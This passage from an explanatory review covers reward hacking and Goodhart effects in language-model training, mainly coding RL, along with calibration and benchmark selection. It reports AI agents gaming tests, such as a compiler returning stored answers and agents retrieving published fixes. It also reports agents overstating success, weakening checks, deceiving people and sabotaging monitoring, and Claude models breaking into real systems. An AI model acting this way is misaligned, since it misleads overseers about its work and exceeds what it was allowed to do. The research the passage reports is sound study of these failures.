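A common method then subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a fraction p of the programs pass, each passing program gets a weight of √((1 − p)/p). The weight is 1 when half of them pass and about 3.9 when one in 16 does. Rare successes therefore strongly influence the update, regardless of how the programs passed.

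*Kevin* (2025) trained models to write fast code for graphics processors. A small model often couldn't write a correct program, so the only attempts that earned a reward were ones that called the existing code they were supposed to replace. Training then strongly reinforced those attempts. The researchers switched to a more capable model, which could more often earn rewards with correct programs of its own. On harder tasks, it still sometimes optimised the trivial steps and left the computationally demanding ones unchanged.

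Models may also write the tests. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team had models write candidate tests for some coding tasks, then kept the tests that agreed best with a majority of independently generated solutions. This saves the expense of human annotation, but if most of the solutions share a mistake, that mistake can become the expected answer.

Even correct tests usually don't measure whether another programmer could read or maintain the code. Developers can test for more than basic function, as the Qwen team did by adding security checks to some tasks, but they have to think of each requirement and find a way to check it automatically.

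### When training rewards the exploit

The Qwen team also trained an agent on real software problems from public repositories. People had already fixed these problems, so an agent could pass the tests by finding the published fix. The team removed the obvious links to later versions of the code, but as training went on, the agent found other ways to retrieve those versions. The agent needed the internet to install software and read documentation, so cutting off access wasn't practical. Instead, the team blocked commands that combined a repository address with a network tool, and told the agent why.

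The report plots performance on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, during training with and without this block. Without the block, the agent learned to look up solutions, so its score no longer reliably measured programming ability. With the block, the average number of turns per task rose from 50 to 130, which the team interprets as a new ability to do long tasks. Neither curve measures how often the agent cheated. The team assessed that by reading transcripts and found that the improved block had effectively eliminated the problem.

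Smaller experiments give a clearer idea of the cost. *hacktrace* (2026) compared how often trained models passed the tests they could see with how often they passed all the tests. In seven of ten ordinary training runs, the models passed the visible tests on 90–100% of problems but all the tests on only 1.7%. Two other runs collapsed and solved nothing. When the researchers penalised hacking, two runs ended with models that passed all the tests on 38% and 23% of problems, so many of the problems were within the model's reach. (Two other penalised runs still ended in hacking.)

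*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found that models solved fewer programming problems when their training allowed hacking than when it discouraged it. Two small Qwen models trained in an exploitable environment ended up hacking 79% and 75% of the time, and solved 11.5% and 14.0% of a set of LeetCode problems. Versions whose training discouraged hacking hacked 18% and 16% of the time and solved 20.1% and 24.5% of the problems. These versions also scored about 3 to 5 points higher on two other coding benchmarks.

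One possible reason is that the model stops learning once every attempt passes by means of an exploit, because p is then 1 and the weighting formula makes every weight zero. This comparison doesn't establish that the hacking models lost skills they already had, since they may only have failed to learn new ones.

### Passing the visible tests

Agents can also exploit tests without further training if they keep revising a program until it passes. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see a specification and tests that mostly checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests then combined the same features, as real users would. The paper defines the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

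Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but their hidden results varied widely:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler that stored the expected outputs | 97% | 0% |
| Earlier compiler from the same search | 53% | 43% |
| Database with each feature built separately | 100% | 35% |
| C compiler built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% |

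The first compiler recognised the test programs and returned answers from a 2,900-line table instead of compiling them. The agent had already written a real compiler, but the search procedure chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. Selecting for this proxy reduced the score on the hidden tests from 43% to zero.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. The database is more typical. It could join two tables or group rows, but failed when a query did both, because the parts didn't share information. Reward hacking is too strong a term for this, since a programmer who builds the features one by one and never gets them to work together has written an incomplete program but hasn't necessarily exploited a test. The hidden tests add no new requirements, but they are harder, so even an honest attempt can leave a large gap between visible and hidden test scores.

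The gap can also be small for bad reasons. On the compiler task, some programs had a gap of zero because they didn't work at all.

Larger tasks had larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the gap at the 90th percentile (the level that only a tenth of runs exceed) grows by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. But size explains only about a fifth of the variation. A big program made of independent parts can be easier than a small one whose parts interact in complicated ways.

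#### More tests and more search

When the visible tests are too simple, adding the missing combinations sometimes helps. On the database task, this cut the gap from 35 points to 9, but the gap grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. The added tests can reveal problems that the agent is still unable to fix.

The supervised compiler's tests had a different kind of gap. The developer used more than 900 test programs, all of them valid C, so the tests didn't check whether the compiler rejected invalid ones. The compiler handled valid programs well but also accepted many invalid ones. Nothing here suggests that it had ever been better at rejecting them.

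More search didn't reliably close the gap either, and an earlier study by the same team suggests that more search can widen it. In that study, agents tried to speed up small pieces of code used to train neural networks. The proxy was the speed of each piece by itself, and the goal was the speed of a full training run that used it. After 10 optimisation steps, the share of tasks with a proxy gain was 26 percentage points higher than the share with a real gain. After 100 steps, it was 58 points higher.

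This resembles the curves for reward models. But a change that produces no measured gain doesn't always make training worse. If a piece of code takes 2% of the training time, making it twice as fast saves only 1%, which measurement noise could easily hide. The researchers counted any result without a measured real improvement as reward hacking, so their overall rate of 74% includes harmless failures as well as changes that slowed training down or broke it.

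### Would maintainers accept the code?

Open-source projects rely on people to decide what to accept, so code that passes even hidden tests may be rejected. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared test results with human review. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects and passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's reviewers then examined 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to be added to the project without changes.

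Only four of the 15 passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, while the original programmers took an average of 1.3 hours to do a task from scratch. So the agent had done useful work, but less than the pass rate implied.

These problems were about as common in submissions that failed the tests as in those that passed. The evidence is weak because there were so few cases, but it suggests that reviewers could learn little about documentation or style from a passing result.

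In METR's larger follow-up study, *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. Most of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68% of them.

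METR divided each model's approval rate by that figure, 68%, to adjust for how strict and inconsistent the reviewers were. If they approved 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, about half of the changes that passed the tests would still not have been merged, and the models' test scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than their scores from maintainers. Some rejected changes were just untidy, but others broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the original problem.

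Both studies support the claim that tests omit important qualities. They are much weaker evidence that training on tests makes those qualities worse, since neither compares a model before and after such training. The agents also had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems.

Maintainers gave newer models' code higher scores, though these scores apparently rose by 9.6 points a year less than the test scores. The increase is some evidence against the idea that developers were raising test scores at the expense of everything else, since maintainers should then have liked newer models' code less. The difference between the two rates is uncertain, and it shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that were the best available at their release. Claude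 Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, which tests tend to miss.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out in a discussion of coding benchmarks that the tests that come with a code change often check for one particular solution and may reject another that works. METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it examined, so it doesn't explain why test results differ from maintainers' judgments.

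Later benchmarks have tried to measure whether code is fit to merge. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, describes one called FrontierCode. It checks whether an agent changed more of the program than it needed to, and runs the agent's own tests on the original faulty code to confirm that they detect the fault. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on FrontierCode's broader set of tasks. Each of these checks measures part of what a reviewer would judge, so it could also be used as a reward in training.

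### What else does a model learn?

When a model learns to pass tests by exploiting them, it writes bad code, and the training might also change how it behaves on other tasks. Anthropic reported an early example in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), where training in simpler settings led models to tamper with their own reward system.

In a November 2025 Anthropic study, models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research (MacDiarmid et al., *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, as described in Rogero's 2026 review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*). RLHF removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the model only in ordinary chats would have missed it.

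The coding reward scored none of these behaviours, so this would be a serious loss of unmeasured qualities. As with the goblins, rewarding one kind of answer seems to have changed others. A model that learns to hack may also learn a general tendency to ignore what people want when it conflicts with the score. The Anthropic researchers reduced the wider effects by telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. This suggests that the effects depend partly on whether the model learned to hack with permission or against instructions.

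Hacking does not always spread from one setting to another. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models exploited a loophole in nearly every training attempt when their instructions hinted at it, but almost stopped once the researchers removed the hint. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary of the project's results, a model that saw cheating in just 1% of its fine-tuning examples went on to hack heavily during reinforcement learning.

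Experiments that deliberately induce reward hacking can establish what it causes, because researchers can compare models that learned it with models that didn't. But they are weak evidence of how often ordinary training has the same effect. Researchers have to leave an exploit available and let the model practise it, while a developer who noticed that most attempts were exploits would normally stop training and fix the tests. Experiments that check for sabotage also use invented situations, and a model might behave differently in real ones.

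#### Evidence from ordinary models

Models that nobody deliberately taught to hack also sometimes put test scores ahead of their instructions. Rogero cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that tested what the model o3 did when people's instructions conflicted with what a grader would reward. The model strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed. In a separate study of real coding sessions, the research group Transluce often found agents overstating their success or weakening checks on their work, with severe cases in nearly 2% of sessions. Both behaviours are failures of honesty that a test suite would not detect, although the Transluce study doesn't establish that training on tests caused them.

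In a 2026 assessment, Anthropic looked for the cause of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. The company blames the models' recklessness in pursuing the task and their biased reasoning, such as dismissing evidence that the targets were real.

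Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning in its training. The reasoning appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but it didn't become more common as training continued, and it became less common when the company added more training on good behaviour. This suggests that the rewards weren't directly encouraging it, but doesn't rule out subtler effects. Anthropic acknowledges that it still can't fully explain what happened.

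### Do more capable models do it more?

A more capable model has less need to hack because it can solve more problems honestly, but it is also better at finding exploits. The studies Rogero collected differ on which effect is stronger.

According to Rogero, a report from the coding company Cursor found that more capable models generally hacked more, though OpenAI's GPT models were an exception. ImpossibleBench, which uses tasks with no honest solution, found the same pattern, but with Claude models as the exception. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its software tasks than any other public model it had tested in the same way. SpecBench, by contrast, found smaller gaps for stronger models.

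However, SpecBench's result is weaker evidence than it seems. Almost every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap is roughly the share of hidden tests that a model failed. The finding that stronger models "hack less" therefore mostly means that they pass more of the hidden tests. This suggests that they write better code, but it is little evidence of how often they would take a shortcut when they found one.

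Differences between the tasks could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a model tries an exploit only when it can't solve a task honestly. Its rate of hacking is then

(1 − s) × f × w

where s is the share of tasks it can solve honestly, f is the chance that it finds an exploit on one of the others, and w is the chance that it uses an exploit it has found. With w fixed at 50%, three imaginary models might give these results:

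| Model | Solves honestly (s) | Finds an exploit (f) | Hacking on ordinary tasks | Hacking on impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 20% | 8% | 10% |
| Medium | 50% | 60% | 15% | 30% |
| Strong | 90% | 90% | 4.5% | 45% |

On ordinary tasks, the rate rises and then falls with ability. On impossible tasks, s is zero, so the rate keeps rising with ability. If the strong model were given harder tasks and could solve only 30% of them, its rate would rise from 4.5% to about 32%.

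Some findings fit this account. Kevin reports that hacking tends to appear when tasks are too hard for the model. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that didn't hack on standard tasks sometimes did on harder versions. But models also sometimes hack before honest work has failed. In SpecBench, the search kept the fake compiler even though the agent could write a real one.

The remaining factor, w, depends on training and instructions as well as ability, which could explain why particular companies' models are exceptions. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's documentation, reports that Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. With instructions not to hack, the rates fell to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was the more capable model, so its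 lower rates suggest that developers can make a model less willing to use exploits while its ability grows.

Reinforcement learning was associated with a rise in exploit rates from 0.6% to 13.9% in Thaman's benchmark, according to a summary by Zhao and colleagues.

Anthropic found a similar improvement when it simulated part of its security incidents. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, though always after correctly stating that the situation was simulated.

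A lower rate of reward hacking doesn't necessarily mean less harm, because sophisticated exploits can be harder for developers to notice and correct. In a review, Rogero is more confident that exploits are becoming more sophisticated than that they are becoming more frequent. Anthropic expects that reducing reward hacking during training will get harder as models advance.

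## Are losses of calibration and variety Goodhart's law or ordinary trade-offs?

Training against automatic checks can also make a model worse without any exploit. Suppose reinforcement learning makes a model better at mathematics, but it now bluffs more often when it doesn't know an answer. The training could have caused this in at least four ways:

- The reward paid for bluffing, because a bluff sometimes scored a point and an admission of ignorance never did.
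- The reward was the same whether or not the model bluffed, and its habits drifted while training improved something else.
- Mathematical skill and honesty competed for something scarce, as tasks compete for a worker's effort in the multitask model.
- Training on mathematics overwrote parameters that had helped the model recognise what it didn't know. Researchers call this forgetting, and it can happen even if the reward measures mathematical skill perfectly.

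If bluffing raised the reward or didn't affect it, the loss is an example of Goodhart's law, because the developers left a quality they valued out of the reward. Competition between two qualities is an ordinary trade-off, which would remain even if the developers could score both. Forgetting is a side effect of training in stages and isn't evidence that the proxy was bad.

Developers can test whether a quality was lost because the objective omitted it by adding that quality to the objective and training again. If the model stops bluffing and is just as good at mathematics, the two qualities are compatible and the omission was the problem. If its mathematics gets worse, there is a trade-off with that method, though a better method might preserve both.

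The test can't identify forgetting as the cause, because practicing an old skill should restore it whatever caused the loss. To check for forgetting, researchers can train on the same material with a different reward, or with none, as in the experiments that compared warm and neutral answers. If the skill declines every time, the reward is probably not the cause.

### Why guessing pays

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

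Most tests would reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Even guessing someone's birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

Suppose two models take the same 1,000-question test. Both can answer 600 questions correctly and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others. The first model answers "I don't know" to the other 400 and scores 600. The second guesses and scores 700, but gives 300 false answers. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the first model would still score 600 and the second only 400.

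Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They argue that developers who optimise for such benchmarks encourage false answers. Their argument is based on incentives, and they did not train models under different grading rules to measure the effect. It applies most directly to reinforcement learning with automatic checks, where the right-or-wrong score is the reward.

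Some false answers begin in pretraining, before any right-or-wrong grading. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated model with only pretraining will make errors about arbitrary facts even if its training data contain no errors. For facts such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the data, because that share indicates how many facts the data leave out. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Right-or-wrong grading then gives the model no credit for answering "I don't know" instead.

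### Calibration

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model is 70% confident, it is right about 70% of the time. GPT-4 is an early example of a model losing calibration. It was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, according to a 2023 OpenAI chart that Kalai and colleagues reprint.

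The chart uses the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to options A to D, which can differ from the confidence a model expresses in words. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the confidence RLHF-trained models express in words is better calibrated than their probabilities.

A right-or-wrong reward pays for guessing but is indifferent to stated confidence. "It's certainly Paris" and "I'm 60% sure it's Paris" earn the same. Damani and colleagues therefore added a penalty for misplaced confidence. If q is the confidence that the model states, the reward is

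1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, compared with 0.20 for stating 100%. In general, the model does best by stating the true probability p, which earns p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, so in theory the penalty does not reduce accuracy.

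This depends on how the terms are combined. If the reward were only the penalty for misplaced confidence, a model could get a perfect score by giving answers that were certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the squared penalty with a logarithmic one causes a similar problem, because an answer with a 50% chance of being right would then earn −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for an answer certain to be wrong and given with 0% confidence.

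Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so low confidence was often appropriate. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. The last two columns show averages across six other sets of questions.

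| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Other accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the right-or-wrong reward reduced calibration error because the model's accuracy rose by more than its confidence. The trained model was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, which is what it would get by stating 100% confidence every time. On the other questions, its accuracy barely changed, so the extra confidence made its calibration worse.

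The confidence penalty greatly improved calibration on both, while accuracy was slightly lower on HotpotQA and slightly higher elsewhere. In a repeat of the experiment with mathematics problems, accuracy was 72.7% with the penalty and 72.9% without it. By the test, omission explains most of the calibration error in these experiments, with little sign of a trade-off with accuracy.

The improvement lengthened the average HotpotQA answer from 92 to 249 tokens because the model also wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty. When told to skip the analysis, the model averaged 113 tokens per answer, and its calibration error was 0.09, still far below 0.37.

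One variant also showed signs of forgetting. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty before training it on mathematics with reinforcement learning. This copy had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for the version without the fine-tuning and 47.8% for the original model. The two trained versions had the same reward, so the extra fine-tuning probably caused the loss.

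### Admitting ignorance

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how reinforcement learning on mathematics affects how often a model says "I don't know". They told four models to say this when unsure of the answer, then gave them unanswerable problems, such as a word problem with a key number missing. In one test, one version of Qwen2.5-7B said it for 30% of the unanswerable problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models also said it less often after training.

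The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The same model refused 85% of the unanswerable problems. On five tests of ordinary problems, its accuracy averaged 3.6 percentage points lower than after standard training. Two other models also learned to refuse most unanswerable problems, but the smallest hardly changed until such problems made up 30% of its training.

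This looks like a small trade-off, and it grew with the share of unanswerable problems. When half the training problems were unanswerable, the accuracy of another version of Qwen2.5-7B fell from about 55% to 45%. But the unanswerable problems replaced solvable ones, so the model had only half as many solvable problems to learn from. An AI model had written the unanswerable problems by altering real ones, and about 13% of a checked sample were faulty. If some were still solvable, the reward taught the model to refuse them. Adding unanswerable problems without removing solvable ones would give a better estimate of how much they reduce accuracy.

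The reward that Shi, Zhao and Song used also doesn't remove the incentive to bluff on difficult problems. "I don't know" earns a point only if the problem has no answer, so on a solvable problem the model still does better by guessing. It learns to spot impossible problems, which is different from admitting that it can't solve a possible one.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that gives full marks for either a right answer or an admission of uncertainty. After this training, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55.2% of a set of questions about obscure facts. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, so it was mostly declining questions it would have got wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, it would give about 180 right answers and 270 wrong ones. The original model, which rarely declined, would give slightly more right answers but roughly 700 wrong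 ones.

Under this rule, an answer can never score higher than an admission of uncertainty. A model trained only to maximise the reward would decline every question, so training relies on the KL penalty to prevent this. The added term is also a proxy, and developers can over-optimise it.

A smaller reward for declining avoids that problem. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and declining earns a, a model maximizes its expected reward by answering whenever its chance of being right is above a. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this reward directly controls the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate values greatly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

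Some loss of measured accuracy is unavoidable. In the earlier example, the model that stops guessing loses 100 right answers out of 1,000, although its knowledge is unchanged. Those lucky guesses might be worth keeping if someone will check every answer, but not if users will act on the answers without checking them. The right balance depends on the use, so Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state the threshold in the instructions makes sense. One model could then guess when guesses are useful and decline when they are dangerous.

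### Variety and the number of attempts

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. For problems with checkable answers, researchers often measure variety indirectly with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

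Training can raise a model's success rate on the first attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves over many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time. Its average first-attempt success rate is 26%, and with 256 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first probability to 90% and lowers the second to zero, the average rises to 45%, but the model can solve only one of the two problems.

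Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with few attempts, but the models they had started from caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. In one run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original models' success, because for 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that one of them solved, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning.

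#### What the reward ignores

A right-or-wrong reward gives all correct answers the same score. Suppose a model uses one method 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and both always work. Changing this split wouldn't change the average reward, and the exact optimum of the usual RLHF objective would preserve the split, because it multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. Real training doesn't reach that optimum exactly. The model tries the first method more often, so training reinforces it more often, and it can gradually displace the second.

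This is drift, and Yue and colleagues recovered only part of the loss when they sampled the trained model more randomly to match the original model's variety of output. Adding a weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, put the missing quality, variety, into the reward. They divided the model's attempts into groups of k and gave every attempt in a group the full reward if any of them succeeded. A second success in the same group adds no reward, so there is less pressure to repeat a method that already works. Pass@k rose without pass@1 falling, and in some runs pass@1 rose too. By the test, variety was lost there because the reward had omitted it.

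#### How much does variety cost?

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, give evidence that part of the loss of variety comes with almost no gain in accuracy. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 epochs on a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two other benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

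The reason, they argue, is that most training goes to problems the model can already solve. If one of eight attempts succeeds, p is probably around 1/8, and the chance of a success in 256 attempts is already almost 100%. More training on that problem can improve the first attempt but not pass@256. A method that gives most weight to problems with few or no successes had these results:

| Model | MATH-500: 1 attempt | 256 attempts | AIME 2025: 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
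|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| Standard training | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Weighted towards unsolved problems | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The weighted method kept most of the gain in pass@1 and fully restored pass@256. It lost 1.9 points of pass@1 on the first benchmark and 0.9 on the second, so a small trade-off may remain, although AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, which makes its percentages imprecise. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly concludes that training should make the model's answers less varied on easy problems but preserve variety on borderline ones.

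In other cases the conflict is larger. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains why rewarding pass@k can lower pass@1, as earlier work had found in programming tasks. For any single problem, both measures rise with p, the model's chance of solving it in one attempt. But training on pass@k multiplies each problem's influence by k(1 − p)^(k−1). With k = 8, this factor is about 5.6 for a problem the model solves 5% of the time and less than a millionth for one it solves 90% of the time. If the changes that help with the hard problem interfere with the easy one, training will make the model worse at the easy one.

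*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that such a conflict is sometimes unavoidable. In its model, an AI chooses among several strategies, each of which solves some problems that no other strategy can. Suppose algebra solves 60% of the problems, geometry solves the rest, and the AI uses each half the time. Its success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) is 50%. If it uses algebra 90% of the time, pass@1 rises to 58%, but its chance of solving a geometry problem falls from 50% to 10%. No change in how often it uses each strategy can improve pass@1 without lowering its chance of solving some problem.

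The proof assumes that the AI uses the same mixture of strategies for every problem. A model that can recognise a geometry problem could use geometry for it and algebra for the others, and solve them all. Liu also shows that if the model could learn a separate policy for each problem, idealised training would never make any problem harder. Real models fall between these extremes because they share parameters across problems but also respond to each problem's content. The theorem explains how a real trade-off could arise, but not how large it is in practice.

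#### Can reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Yue and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion from their results that current reinforcement learning only makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. A fall in pass@256 doesn't prove this, because the score can also fall when a model learns to solve some new problems but loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that some problems the original model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training, while a larger number became unsolvable. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

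*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, but a teacher guided the models on the hardest problems. This guidance adds outside knowledge, so the experiment doesn't test what the reward had omitted. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning mostly improves selection on tasks a model already does well, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability. Yue and colleagues also left open whether much longer training would change their result.

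#### Open-ended answers

In mathematics, variety is mainly useful for finding a right answer. In stories or advice, people may value variety for its own sake, and pass@k doesn't measure that value. A judge that compares only two stories at a time can't detect a repeated opening line like the one in Raychev and colleagues' experiment, but a reward that compared many stories together could discourage it. If the average story then got worse, there would be a real trade-off between quality and variety.

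Different models' answers can also become more alike. Two companies' chatbots might offer the same list of ten varied business ideas. Rewarding each model for variety in its own answers wouldn't prevent this, since neither company's reward depends on the other model's answers.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the ability that a model loses when developers train it to be helpful, honest or safe. Much of this loss seems to be forgetting rather than a necessary trade-off. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) summarises the main findings. RLHF made OpenAI's InstructGPT worse at some standard language tasks, and mixing pretraining data back in greatly reduced the damage. In another set of models, those below about 10 billion parameters lost ability after RLHF, while those with 13 and 52 billion improved on some tests. Averaging a model's parameters from before and after alignment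 training also reduces the loss.

The effect of model size could reflect either forgetting or competition for limited capacity, since a larger model should suffer less from both. The recovery from mixing in old data is better evidence for distinguishing them. In InstructGPT, mixing in old data didn't make people like the answers less, so most of the lost ability was compatible with the new training.

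Shi, Zhao and Song borrowed the term for their "hallucination tax", but their result has a different main cause. Their standard reward gave nothing for "I don't know", so training directly discouraged that answer. Practising old skills would not remove the incentive to avoid it.

### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining left OLMo-1B worse after instruction training. This result is harder to classify because pretraining doesn't reward a model for being hard to fine-tune. They attribute the decline to the parameters becoming more sensitive to change as pretraining continues, so that an update of a given size does more damage to what the model has learned.

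On this account, two of the causes act in sequence. During pretraining, the model becomes less able to absorb later changes, which the loss does not measure. During fine-tuning, the model then forgets more than it otherwise would. The problem would not be visible from either stage alone, because the pretraining loss can keep improving and fine-tuning can still teach the new skill.

Developers could apply the test by fine-tuning copies of the model saved at intervals during pretraining and keeping the one that performs best afterwards. For OLMo-1B, that would mean keeping the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens rather than 3 trillion. If they only want a finished chatbot, stopping there loses nothing, and the extra pretraining was over-optimisation. If they also want to release the pretrained model as it is, they may have to choose between a better chatbot and a better pretrained model.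 Gentler fine-tuning, or mixing in pretraining data as with InstructGPT, might remove the need to choose.

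## What happens when published benchmarks become targets?

A developer who saves several versions of a model and keeps the one that scores best on a test is optimising, with the test score as the proxy. Often the test is a published benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models from different companies. High scores attract attention and customers, so developers have good reason to aim for them. The crudest way is to train on the benchmark's own questions, which most researchers regard as cheating. But a benchmark can also shape a model that was never trained on its questions.

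### Influence without the questions

Developers can choose training data that resembles the benchmark. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website that scores models by having users vote between two anonymous models' answers to their prompts. The researchers fine-tuned models on the same total amount of data but varied the share that came from the Arena. The model trained with no Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a separate test built from Arena prompts, while the model trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Other tasks showed little benefit, so the model had mostly learned what Arena users ask for and like, though the result doesn't show that anything got worse.

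A benchmark can also determine the reward. A company that wants a higher score for repairing software can collect thousands of similar repairs and train a model to pass their unit tests. The training then adopts the benchmark's grading rules too. For example, if a wrong answer is penalized no more than "I don't know", training for the score rewards guessing.

A company that ignores the benchmark during training can still use it to decide what to release, which applies best-of-n selection to whole models instead of single answers. Developers often finish with several candidates that are good at different things, and they may choose the one with a clear lead in a public ranking.

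### Private testing and Llama 4

Singh and colleagues examined data on about 2 million Arena votes. Several of them work at Cohere, which has its own models in the ranking. The researchers found that the Arena let some developers enter several anonymous variants of a model, see how each one did, and publish only the score they preferred. For January to March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs.

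Meta's tests came just before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. One of the new models, Maverick, entered the Arena's public ranking in second place. But the version that earned this score was an experimental one tuned for conversation, and Meta released a different version for people to download. The downloadable version came 32nd when the Arena tested it. The early votes may have accurately measured what users liked, but they were for the experimental version.

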